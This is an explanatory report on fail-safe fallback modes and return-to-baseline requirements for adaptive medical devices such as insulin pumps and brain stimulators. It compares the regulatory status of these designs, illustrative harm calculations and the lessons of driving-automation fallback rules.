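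In BG-run mode, the iLet still gives the meal doses it has learned, and may give a correction when the wearer enters a high value. A low value can suspend background insulin for up to an hour. The device keeps learning only if the wearer enters at least 70 values in 24 hours, about one every 20 minutes, so in practice learning nearly always stops. The limit on background and correction insulin in one step rises from 3 units to 6 because the wearer is expected to enter values less often than the sensor sends them. This fallback mode can therefore give a larger single correction than normal operation, which makes a mistyped value more dangerous.

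The two kinds of baseline can fail in opposite directions. Suppose a t:slim user's rate was programmed a year ago at 0.8 units an hour, but the user now needs 1.2. Over an eight-hour night the pump gives 3.2 units too little, and glucose rises. The iLet's stored doses would usually be closer to the wearer's present needs. But suppose an infection in the past week raised those needs to 1.6 units an hour, the stored doses match that level, and the sensor fails just as the wearer recovers and needs only 1.2. The iLet then gives 3.2 units too much overnight. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dl, the excess could in principle lower it by 160 mg/dl. The wearer could prevent this by measuring their glucose and entering the low value, but only if they are awake.

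BG-run mode also falls short of a full return to a baseline validated before adaptation. The manufacturer can validate the method for storing and using learned doses, but the doses themselves come from the adaptation. The mode stops further learning but keeps what the device has already learned, which is sensible when the sensor fails but does not help if the device has learned the wrong doses. A programmed rate avoids this problem because the adaptive software does not set it.

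After 72 hours in BG-run mode, the iLet stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects. The cutoff prevents indefinite dosing on old information but leaves the wearer without treatment, so ADCES calls a backup plan for insulin delivery vital. The iLet displays the wearer's daily, background and meal insulin totals, which could help to work out injection doses.

### The DyNeuMo Mk-2 neurostimulator

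*DyNeuMo Mk-2* (Toth, Zamora and colleagues, 2020) describes a research implant with a fixed fallback that the adaptive algorithm cannot alter. The device stimulates the brain to treat conditions such as epilepsy. It follows a 24-hour schedule in half-hour steps and can also respond to sudden events using either a motion sensor or electrical signals from the brain. The clinician must choose one of these two inputs, a restriction intended to reduce risk.

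The algorithm can choose only among stimulation programs that the clinician has stored, up to eight in the schedule. Eight programs allow 56 possible switches from one to another, few enough to test each one. Toth and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the treatments available, but prefer it as a way to contain the algorithm's risk. The clinician also chooses the fallback program and sets how gradually stimulation changes, since abrupt changes can cause tingling.

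A patient who dislikes how the adaptive algorithm affects them can press a button on a handheld controller. This disables the algorithm and starts the fallback program, which does not respond to the sensors. Manual commands take priority over everything else. The paper is less clear about conflicts between the schedule and the rapid responses. One passage gives priority to the rapid responses, while another describes the device as following whichever trigger came last. Under the second rule, a scheduled change at 2:00 could cut short the response to a seizure that began at 1:59.

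The button works only if the patient recognises the problem and can press it. Someone having a seizure usually can't, and someone asleep may not notice that stimulation has changed. A carer could help, but an automatic trigger would be safer. For example, the implant could switch to its fallback program if it had changed programs an implausible number of times in an hour.

The published tests were also limited to the bench. The researchers ran the schedule for 24 hours and fed the device signals recorded earlier from a human thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The device detected a seizure, started the planned response and stopped it when the seizure ended. These tests show that the electronics follow the rules, but they cannot show how a patient's brain would respond to the adaptive programs or to the fallback.

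Clinicians and researchers set up the DyNeuMo Mk-2's event detection using each patient's recordings, so the device does not learn by itself. Its fallback ends closed-loop control and has no learning to undo. The same design could work for an implant that did learn, as long as the learning software could not change the stored programs, the speed of transitions or the fallback itself.

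## Should the return to baseline be required?

Regulators have good reason to require that an adaptive device have a recently tested safe state. They have less reason to require every device to return to its original settings, which may no longer suit the patient. Neither US nor EU law generally requires devices to revert to a fail-safe state, although some rules come close.

Suppose clinicians set a Parkinson's patient's brain stimulator to a constant 2 milliamps two years ago, then turned on an algorithm that learns. The stimulator now delivers between 2.5 and 3.5 milliamps, and she moves better, so her doctors have cut her medication. If the device had to revert to its baseline, she would get 2 milliamps again, but with less medication than she took when that level was set. The case is hypothetical because today's adaptive stimulators mostly follow rules that clinicians set.

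### Who has proposed it?

The idea appeared early in research on brain stimulators. *A translational platform for prototyping closed-loop neuromodulation systems* (Afshar, Khambhati and colleagues, 2013) described an experimental Medtronic system in which a computer outside the body could control the implant. If the researcher's algorithm behaved unexpectedly, the external equipment returned the implant to a "safe, pre-programmed stimulation state". The algorithm could also choose only settings within limits the researcher had fixed. These safeguards mattered because, in animal tests, moderate stimulation calmed one kind of brain activity but strong stimulation set off activity resembling a seizure.

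Later research implants had the baseline built into their design. The DyNeuMo Mk-2 had to offer everything approved stimulators offer. Toth and colleagues point out that the patient still has ordinary stimulation if someone turns off the research features. *A clinical grade neurostimulation implant for hierarchical control of physiological activity* (Benjaber, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) presents the device's successor, in which a daily schedule sets the baseline treatment and the adaptive rules work on top of it.

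The clearest general recommendation comes from *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2026), which says that an automated stimulator "should switch to a fallback mode" when it is unclear whether it is delivering appropriate adaptive stimulation. The fallback could be a fixed setting within the safe, therapeutic range, manual control or no stimulation at all. The device should stay in this mode until its records show that the problem has gone. Uncertainty is a broader trigger than the detected fault in the FDA's definition of a fallback mode. Acting on uncertainty would catch more problems but also cause more false alarms.

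The engineer Timothy Denison is an author of all four papers, and employees of two stimulator manufacturers, Medtronic and Saluda Medical, helped write the 2026 paper. The papers' agreement shows that people who build these devices think reversion is practical, but because the papers are not independent, it is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

Proposals for other devices differ on what the safe state should be. *PQ-Neurolink*, a design for secure communication in brain-computer interfaces, would have a robotic or prosthetic limb stop or hold its last position if the connection became unreliable. A stimulator would switch off until the connection was restored. For the patient with Parkinson's disease, that is nearly the opposite of falling back to constant stimulation. Mourad, writing about systems that try to improve a user's mental performance, wants every intervention to be interruptible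 and reversible. He adds that the software must not respond to a refusal by immediately trying something else. In surgical robotics, the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a monitor that switches to a backup controller, but reports that fewer than 3% of applied studies include any formal safety guarantees.

A related proposal deals with company failure rather than device failure. When Second Sight Medical Products collapsed in 2020, hundreds of blind patients were left with retinal implants that nobody supported. The MIT essay *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* (2026) calls for a "Neuro-Escrow Standard" covering the source code and model weights of essential neural prostheses. Escrow would help engineers maintain an unsupported device, but it would not protect a patient whose stimulator malfunctioned overnight. A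 baseline stored in the implant could protect that patient, and it could keep working without the company's servers.

### What is binding, recommended or only proposed?

The rules that bind manufacturers today deal with particular faults. The United States, for example, has a rule for infusion pumps that lose contact with their dosing software. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers of programmable devices to take appropriate steps to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a single fault. A return to baseline is one way to comply with either rule, but neither requires it.

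For closed-loop devices in general, the FDA only recommends fallback modes. It asks manufacturers to describe all of them in their applications, so a reviewer can at least question a poor choice. The FDA also notes that safe mitigations "are not the same for all patient populations", which is a reason to be careful about imposing one baseline on every device. The IEC standard on closed-loop controllers is voluntary too, although following it helps a manufacturer show that a design is sound.

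The EU's AI Act will add two relevant duties for medical devices from August 2028. The law takes full effect that year, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article doesn't require the device to stop by itself, and it doesn't define the safe state. For the patient with the stimulator, turning the current off could be more dangerous than letting it continue, so the device's manufacturer would have a strong argument that the safe state is some form of constant stimulation.

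Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Manufacturers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article therefore allows a fail-safe plan but does not require one. Manufacturers of systems that continue to learn must also remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A learning stimulator is exposed to this risk because each change in stimulation alters the brain signal it learns from next.

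Both duties could shrink before they reach any medical device, either through the Commission's further acts or through the proposed revision of device law.

| Source | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule on certain infusion pumps | Safe treatment after loss of contact with dosing software | Binding |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Reduction of risks from a single fault | Binding |
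| AI Act, Article 14 | A way for a person to stop the system in a safe state | Binding on devices from August 2028, unless amended |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience, with fail-safe plans as one option | Binding on devices from August 2028, unless amended |
| FDA guidance and IEC standard on closed-loop devices | Fallback modes designed for foreseeable faults | Recommended or voluntary |
| Marks and colleagues | Fallback whenever suitable stimulation is in doubt | Proposed |

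### The argument for reversion

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can test in advance everything that an adaptive device might do.
2. Someone has tested the baseline.
3. The device, or a person watching it, can detect a fault in time.
4. Switching to the baseline is safer than continuing.

If all four are true, returning to baseline limits the harm from untested behaviour to the period before detection. That alone does not justify requiring it by law, because a simpler measure might limit the harm just as well.

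The claim about testing is the most secure. Suppose the patient's stimulator can choose among 20 strengths, five frequencies and five pulse lengths. That gives 500 settings and 249,500 switches from one to another, even ignoring the time of day and the patient's medication. A manufacturer could allow far fewer settings, as the makers of the DyNeuMo Mk-2 did, but no trial of ordinary length could show how a brain responds to two years of changing stimulation.

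### A baseline can go out of date

Constant stimulation has a much longer record than adaptive stimulation. The review *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* cites decades of large randomised trials and long-term follow-up for it. That evidence supports constant stimulation as a type of treatment but does not show that 2 milliamps is still right for this patient.

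Her disease has probably progressed since her clinicians chose that setting, and she now takes less medication. The stimulation may also have changed her brain. Denison and Morrell (2022), in *Neuromodulation in 2035*, observe that the benefits of stimulation often grow over months, as in recovery after stroke, or over years, as in epilepsy. They infer that lasting changes in the nervous system account for part of the benefit. If so, the old setting would act on a brain that has changed since her clinicians tested that setting. Going back to 2 milliamps could leave her slow, stiff and at risk of falling, even if the device reverted perfectly.

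The baseline may also have been poor from the start. *Epilepsy Personal Assistant Device* describes a system that controls an implanted stimulator from outside the body, and lists unsafe programs set by a physician among the system's main remaining risks. Another is a slow change in electrical resistance at the electrodes, which can make sensing and stimulation less effective. Returning to baseline would not correct that change, because the baseline uses the same electrodes.

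Supporters of reversion can reply that these objections apply to an old or badly chosen baseline, and that clinicians can test a new one. This is a good reply, but it changes the proposal. The manufacturer would have to do more than store the original settings, and somebody would have to keep checking that the baseline still worked.

### Faults that nobody notices

An adaptive device can treat a patient badly while every part of it works as designed, and a fault detector would then find nothing wrong. Benjaber and colleagues placed their implant in salt water and fed it simulated brain signals that followed the daily pattern of a patient with Parkinson's disease. They programmed it to raise stimulation from 0.5 to 3 milliamps whenever the signal crossed a threshold, which they had set for daytime activity. Stimulation rose during the day as expected, but at night the signal was weaker and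 stimulation never rose, although a real patient might still have needed more.

Harm can also appear long after its cause. The same researchers gave a healthy monkey stimulation that responded to its brain activity while it slept. The next day, the animal was less alert and performed worse on a task. A monitor that checked only for an immediate bad reaction would have missed this.

Slow decline may be the hardest to detect. Marks and colleagues explain that in one approved epilepsy implant, some of the thresholds for detecting seizures adjust continuously to a long-term average of the patient's brain signals. This helps the implant stay sensitive without too many false detections. But if the patient's stimulator measured its performance the same way, two years of gradual worsening could become part of the average.

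The case for reversion still holds after these examples, but more narrowly, because reversion protects the patient only once a fault is detected. A fallback doesn't make an undetected fault any worse, provided that people are as careful as they would be without it. But if the patient's clinic checked her less often because the device was supposed to catch its own faults, reversion could increase the harm from the faults the device missed.

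### When switching does harm

Whether switching is safer than continuing depends on what has gone wrong. If the stimulator is causing painful muscle contractions, almost any tested setting is better. If it has only become a little less effective, a sudden move to a two-year-old setting could easily be worse, especially if the patient is driving. Switching gradually reduces the danger from the change itself, but it cannot make an unsuitable setting safe.

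Some treatments cannot safely stop. Abrupt loss of stimulation can bring a severe return of symptoms in advanced Parkinson's disease, so "off" would be a poor baseline for this patient. The epilepsy implant, by contrast, suspends treatment after a serious internal error until a clinician reprograms it, according to Marks and colleagues. It stimulates only when it detects abnormal activity, for an average of about three minutes a day, so it has no established constant setting to return to. In a study of patients who had used the implant for about three years, seizures had fallen by 82%, and a patient whose device shuts down may lose some of that protection. A law requiring every device to return to an earlier treatment might force a redesign of this implant, while a law requiring a safe state would let the manufacturer argue that stopping qualifies.

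Another objection is that after two years of automatic adjustment, the patient and her clinic may have forgotten how to manage her symptoms by hand. If the baseline were manual control, this could defeat the purpose of the fail-safe. A constant setting requires no skill at the moment of the switch, but someone must still find a better setting afterwards, which could take several visits.

### Counting the harm

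A simple calculation shows how much the case for requiring a return to baseline depends on false alarms. Suppose that two faults occur in 1,000 patient-days and the device detects 80% of faults. Assume also that an uncorrected fault causes 10 units of harm, and that each reversion causes 1 unit because the patient temporarily loses the benefit of adaptation.

harm without reversion = 2 × 10 = 20

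harm with reversion = (1.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 10) = 5.6

Reversion therefore saves 14.4 units if there are no false alarms. Each false alarm causes an unnecessary reversion, which reduces the saving by 1 unit. With five false alarms, the net saving is 14.4 − 5 = 9.4 units. With 20, reversion does more harm than good, because 14.4 − 20 = −5.6. The device would then revert about once every 46 days, and nearly all of those reversions would be unnecessary.

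More generally, reversion is worthwhile as long as

false alarms per detected fault < (harm of a fault ÷ harm of a reversion) − 1

In the example, the limit is nine false alarms for every detected fault. If an uncorrected fault caused 100 units of harm instead of 10, the limit would be 99. A device whose faults can kill should therefore revert on much weaker evidence than one whose faults cause discomfort.

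An outdated baseline changes the result. Suppose that each reversion causes the patient 4 units of harm because 2 milliamps no longer controls her symptoms. Reverting after detected faults then prevents only 1.6 × (10 − 4) = 9.6 units of harm, while five false alarms cause 20. The net effect is an increase of 10.4 units of harm, although the detector is as accurate as before.

Delay in switching to the baseline also reduces the benefit. With a good baseline and five false alarms, the gain falls from 9.4 to 4.6 if each detected fault does 3 units of harm before the switch. All these figures are invented, but a regulator could ask manufacturers to estimate the real ones. Nobody can tell whether a fallback protects patients without knowing the false alarm rate and the harm a reversion causes.

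### What clinicians say

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland who work with closed-loop devices: 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists. Seven stressed the need for clearly defined safety boundaries, for example to prevent dangerous effects while a patient is driving. Several wanted hard limits to keep automatic changes in stimulation within clinically safe levels. Eight said AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it.

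These answers support limits and human control more directly than reversion. The interviews were about how well clinicians need to understand such systems, and the published results do not include views on returning to a baseline. The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The researchers found participants partly through referrals, and only two of the 26 women they approached took part.

One participant doubted that adaptive features would improve deep brain stimulation by as much as 30%. If that is right, patients would lose little by going back to a well-chosen constant setting, which strengthens the case for reversion. It also weakens the case for putting a learning algorithm in the stimulator at all.

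### Would something simpler work?

Output limits are the most obvious alternative to a return to baseline. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking* kept stimulation strength between 50% and 100% of each patient's best clinical setting, so patients always received some treatment and never more than the established dose. Such limits work immediately, need no fault detector and cause no false alarms, but they cannot correct a bad choice within the permitted range.

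If limits reduce the harm of an uncorrected fault from 10 units to 6, the earlier assumptions give the following totals per 1,000 patient-days.

| Design | Harm with 5 false alarms | Harm with 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 20 |
| Limits alone | 12 | 12 |
| Reversion alone | 10.6 | 25.6 |
| Limits and reversion | 9 | 24 |

Limits alone are better than a fallback that reacts too often. When the detector is reliable, combining limits with reversion does best, but reversion adds only 3 units of benefit over limits alone. A manufacturer with tight limits could reasonably argue that its device doesn't need automatic reversion, at least if faults within the limits cause little harm.

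Human confirmation is another option, but it suits slow changes better than fast ones, because nobody can approve an adjustment that must happen within seconds. Afshar and colleagues note that reprogramming sessions may be weeks or months apart, which is too infrequent even for many daily changes. A clinician could still approve any increase in the maximum strength, much as doctors approved large changes to insulin settings in one of the trials described earlier. The request would have to be in clinical terms because, as Schopp and colleagues point out, clinicians are not usually trained to read raw brain signals. They would have little basis for refusing a new signal threshold, but they could judge a request to raise a patient's maximum from 3 to 3.5 milliamps if it came with a record of her symptoms.

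A person could also confirm each reversion before it happens. If a nurse reviewed each alarm and correctly dismissed 15 of the 20 false ones, the net loss of 5.6 units in the first calculation would become a gain of 9.4, minus any harm during the wait. Waiting for review is sensible when the stimulator has only become less effective, but dangerous output needs an immediate response.

The best way to deal with an outdated baseline is to retest it regularly. The article *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* argues that a single approval does not suit brain-computer interfaces that keep learning, and that regulators need ways to audit the software over time. The same reasoning applies to each patient's baseline. Every six months, the clinician could turn off adaptation, find a fixed setting that works with the patient's current medication, and store it. Testing the setting at home for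 a few days would be more informative than an hour in the clinic, which cannot show how the patient sleeps.

The clinician should choose the new baseline by examining the patient rather than simply copying the average the algorithm has reached. Otherwise the new baseline could preserve the algorithm's mistakes, and small errors could build up, as in bio-creep. Keeping a record of earlier settings would make such a trend easier to see.

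These tests would take time and might cause discomfort, but the example suggests that they could be worthwhile. With five false alarms, bringing the harm from each reversion back down from 4 units to 1 prevents 19.8 units of harm per 1,000 patient-days. Testing every six months means about 5.5 tests in that time, so the tests would prevent more harm than they cause if each one causes less than about 3.6 units.

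A legal duty could follow the same logic. The manufacturer would have to specify a safe state for each serious kind of fault, or show that limits on the device's output make one unnecessary. It would also have to report how often the device reverts without good reason, and set a date after which a clinician must retest the baseline. Under this rule, the patient's stimulator would fall back to a constant setting from her latest check-up, while the epilepsy implant could still switch itself off.

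## What does the comparison with self-driving vehicles show?

The rules for self-driving vehicles show that it is fairly easy to require a fallback when one safe state suits almost every failure. A car that can no longer drive itself can usually stop. Many medical devices must keep treating the patient, so their fallback has to work as a treatment. The comparison is less useful for updates, because the levels of driving automation measure how much a system does without human help, while a regulator reviewing an update needs to know how much the system has changed.

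### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The usual scale for driving automation has six levels. It comes from the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person |
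| 1, driver assistance | Person and system share the work | Person | Person |
| 2, partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | System, in stated conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The person's job changes most at level 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour, but the person must watch the road throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide to the scale, counts anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. An official European Union text on driver assistance says that only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage.

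A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 4 in a car park and level 0 on the road home. It also describes the roles the designer intended for the person and the system, so a driver who falls asleep at level 2 is still the driver. SAE International attaches no safety requirements to the levels, and a high level does not prove that a system drives well.

### From level 3 to level 4

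When an automated driving system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, either a person takes over driving or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

Suppose a radar sensor fails on a motorway. At level 3, the system alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps at a lower speed. The person then drives on or brings the car to a stop. At level 4, the system has to handle the failure itself. It might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help, using backup power if the main supply has failed.

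Some level 3 systems can also stop by themselves when the shoulder is clear, but they are still classed as level 3 because they cannot do this in every situation that requires it. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions. Medical regulators should do the same, because a trial showing that a pump controls glucose well is not evidence that it hands over control safely when its sensor fails.

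The weak point of level 3 is that the person may not respond. Under J3016, a separate vehicle function may then stop the car in its path. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules on automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 go further. They require a feature that relies on a person to check that the person is ready before it hands over, and to bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. An equivalent rule for insulin pumps would be harder to write, because stopping can create a new danger for the wearer, as when the iLet stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without its sensor.

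Vehicles and medical devices also differ on whether a person may take over. SAE International allows the designer of a level 4 vehicle to prevent passengers from taking over, because an unprepared passenger could cause a crash. The FDA recommends that closed-loop medical devices have a fallback mode that lets the user take over. That makes sense in a hospital, where a clinician can examine the patient and often knows things the sensor cannot detect.

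### Scales for medical robots and medical AI

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known scale for medical robots, which also has six levels. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements, and at level 1 it guides or steadies them. At level 2 it carries out a task the surgeon has started, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 it proposes a strategy for the surgeon to approve. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it needs no human. The upper levels mostly concern who makes the decisions, so the scale has no clear equivalent of the level at which a vehicle becomes responsible for its own fallback.

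IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment, offers non-binding guidance. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree and considers four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A device can perform some of these and leave the others to a person. Describing each function separately gives a reviewer more information than a single number, because it shows which functions rely on human judgement.

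*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for medical AI agents, drawing on the scales for driving and surgical robots. An assisted agent makes suggestions that a clinician must confirm. A cooperative agent breaks a task into parts and uses other software, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls in a person only for exceptions. The paper reports that no current system fully achieves this third level.

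The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI also considers how serious errors would be. One axis of its grid divides what the software does into four levels, which Lenz lists as non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a professional's supervision and fully autonomous action. The other axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

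The table places three devices from earlier sections on each scale. The fit is approximate because the designers of these scales had other products in mind.

| Scale | Embolism detector | Software that recommends ventilator settings | iLet insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving levels, by analogy | 0, it only informs | 0, it only recommends | About 3, the wearer must respond to faults |
| Surgical robot levels | 0 | 0 | 2, it performs a set task |
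| IEC functions the device performs | Monitoring, generating a finding | Monitoring, generating and selecting a setting | All four for most doses |
| Zhu and colleagues | Assisted | Assisted | Beyond cooperative for dosing, but it runs no whole workflow |
| FDA grid | Action-directing, severe | Action-directing, severe | Autonomous action, severe |

The driving scale puts the two advisory products at the bottom, although a wrong recommendation from either could kill. The FDA's grid corrects this. According to Innolitics, the paper places advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care high on the grid, even though the software only gives information. It places autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection below autonomously ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

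Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In her reading, more autonomy means less oversight and therefore a higher probability that a wrong output does harm. That holds only if the error rate stays the same. An autonomous device that is rarely wrong may harm fewer patients than an advisory one that is often wrong but that busy clinicians tend to believe. The risk also depends on who uses the device. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer.

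Manufacturers cannot yet use the grid to work out what they must do because, as Covington points out, the FDA has not linked its regions to device classes I to III or to a level of scrutiny.

### Autonomy and adaptivity

Autonomy is how much a device does without a person, and adaptivity is how much it changes. Each can exist without the other.

An implanted defibrillator can be highly autonomous without adapting. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, often while the patient is unconscious and nobody else is near. It can follow fixed rules for years, and only a clinician changes its settings.

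Conversely, an embolism detector could retrain itself every night and still never make a decision on its own, as long as a radiologist read every scan.

Zhu and colleagues conflate learning with autonomy when they count self-evolving agents among the steps towards full autonomy. Learning may reduce the supervision an agent needs, but a locked agent could also run a whole workflow, and one that learns constantly could still need approval for every action.

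A regulator therefore cannot decide how to review an update from the device's level of autonomy alone. Suppose one manufacturer corrects a spelling mistake on the defibrillator's programming screen and another changes the rule for recognising a dangerous rhythm. Neither update alters the level of autonomy, but only the new rule needs extensive testing. The reviewer has to know what changed, how much the change could affect the device's behaviour and whether anyone tested the result.

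Autonomy still affects how much harm a bad update does. A rough calculation separates the two influences:

extra harmful errors per year = harmful updates released × cases before discovery × added error rate × share of errors nobody catches

Adaptivity mainly affects the number of harmful updates, and autonomy the share of errors that nobody catches. Suppose that 5% of updates to a detector are harmful and still pass their tests. Each then affects 500 scans before anyone discovers the problem and adds errors to 2% of them. If the detector changes every month and radiologists catch 80% of the errors, the expected number that reach patients is

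12 × 0.05 × 500 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 1.2 a year

A fully autonomous detector with one update a year has no radiologist to catch errors, but far fewer chances to go wrong:

1 × 0.05 × 500 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.5 a year

On these invented figures, the less autonomous product does more harm through its updates. Radiologists might discover a bad update sooner, which could make the autonomous detector the more harmful of the two. If the autonomous detector also changed every month, its figure would rise to 6.

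Some updates change the level of autonomy. If the manufacturer removed the radiologist's check, the same neural network would become a much riskier product, and the change would probably fall outside any change control plan. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA paper discusses the risk grid and change control separately, which is the right approach as long as reviewers use both.

### A car can stop, but a ventilator cannot

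Stopping a car can be dangerous, especially in a motorway lane at night. A standard from ISO (2024) distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and sets test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The new UN rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. Some of these places are more dangerous than others, but stopping in any of them ends the driving task.

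This is a good model for the embolism detector, because a hospital can switch it off. A hospital can't do that with a ventilator breathing for a paralysed patient, who could suffer brain damage within minutes. The ventilator needs a fail-operational design, which keeps the essential function running after a fault, perhaps in a reduced form.

Suppose a ventilator uses adaptive software to adjust the size and timing of each breath. If the software fails, the ventilator could continue at a fixed rate and volume that a clinician has recently confirmed, so the patient would lose the fine adjustment but keep breathing. A battery would take over if the power failed, and the alarm would bring someone who could ventilate the patient with a hand-operated bag if the machine failed completely.

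Vehicle engineers have already worked on part of this problem, because even a car that is about to stop needs working steering and brakes. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) describes designs that run the fallback controller on a separate processor, so that it keeps running if the main AI system stalls. A ventilator could use the same arrangement. The fixed mode should also share as few sensors and other parts as possible with the adaptive software.

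A medical device's fallback also has to last much longer than a car's. A car may need only a minute to reach the shoulder, and SAE International allows it to do so at reduced speed, in what engineers call "limp-home mode". A ventilator may need to run in its reduced mode for hours, and a brain stimulator until the next clinic appointment.

A medical baseline can go out of date over such periods, whereas a parked car is as safe next year as it is today. Vehicle rules therefore do not need to require ongoing retesting of the baseline.

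### How long people take to resume control

If the fallback is a person, the device has to remain safe until that person takes control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Responses were slower and more variable when people had been doing something else.

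*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. People responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover. They responded more slowly when they were using a handheld device or doing a task that occupied their eyes. Much of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants know they are in a study and cannot be hurt.

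A driver can also take hold of the wheel before regaining control of the vehicle. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A test that measured only the time until a driver grasped the wheel would have missed most of that period.

These findings support some general rules for medical devices. A manufacturer should design for people who respond slowly, since they are in the most danger and an average response time doesn't show how long they take. It should measure the time until treatment is safe again, not only the time until someone silences the alarm. It should also test people who are busy or have just woken up.

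The numbers from driving do not apply directly to medical devices. A driver sits at the controls, while a nurse may be in another room responding to another patient's alarm. But some medical faults develop slowly. If a pump wearer's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dl a minute, it drops by less than 1 mg/dl in 26 seconds, but by 60 mg/dl if the wearer takes half an hour to wake. Low glucose can also cause confusion or unconsciousness, so the fault may disable the person who is supposed to deal with it. Drowsiness can similarly keep a driver from responding, but it isn't caused by a fault in the car.

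### Vehicle software updates and change control plans

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021 in countries that apply it, covers software updates to vehicles of all kinds. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates and must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each update, it must record which vehicles are affected, check whether the update changes anything the authorities approved, and assess its effect on safety. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must take it to the approval authority before release.

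Under Regulation 156, the authority approves how a manufacturer handles updates, but it does not authorise particular changes in advance, which an American change control plan would do. A carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector may therefore have to return to the authority, whereas a medical device maker with a suitable plan would not have to return to its regulator.

Regulation 156 is stricter about failed installations. If an update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This binding duty is close to the one that supporters of fail-safe reversion want for medical devices, but it applies only to failed or interrupted installations. It does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car worse at recognising cyclists. The FDA's example question about rollback would cover such an update, but the question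 is not a requirement.

Medical regulators could more easily borrow the regulation's software identification numbers. Software that matters for a vehicle's approval carries a number that inspectors can read from the vehicle. A similar number on each medical device would let a hospital confirm which software version was used to treat a patient. If manufacturers also reported the numbers centrally, researchers could count the updates made under change control plans.

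### The UN rules on automated driving in late 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules require automated vehicles to pose no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

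The approach resembles the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring, and it has the same weakness. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so much depends on how well each authority judges a manufacturer's argument. However, the vehicle rules also impose a firm duty to reach a safe state, which device law generally lacks.

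One set of rules, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to come into force in about a month.

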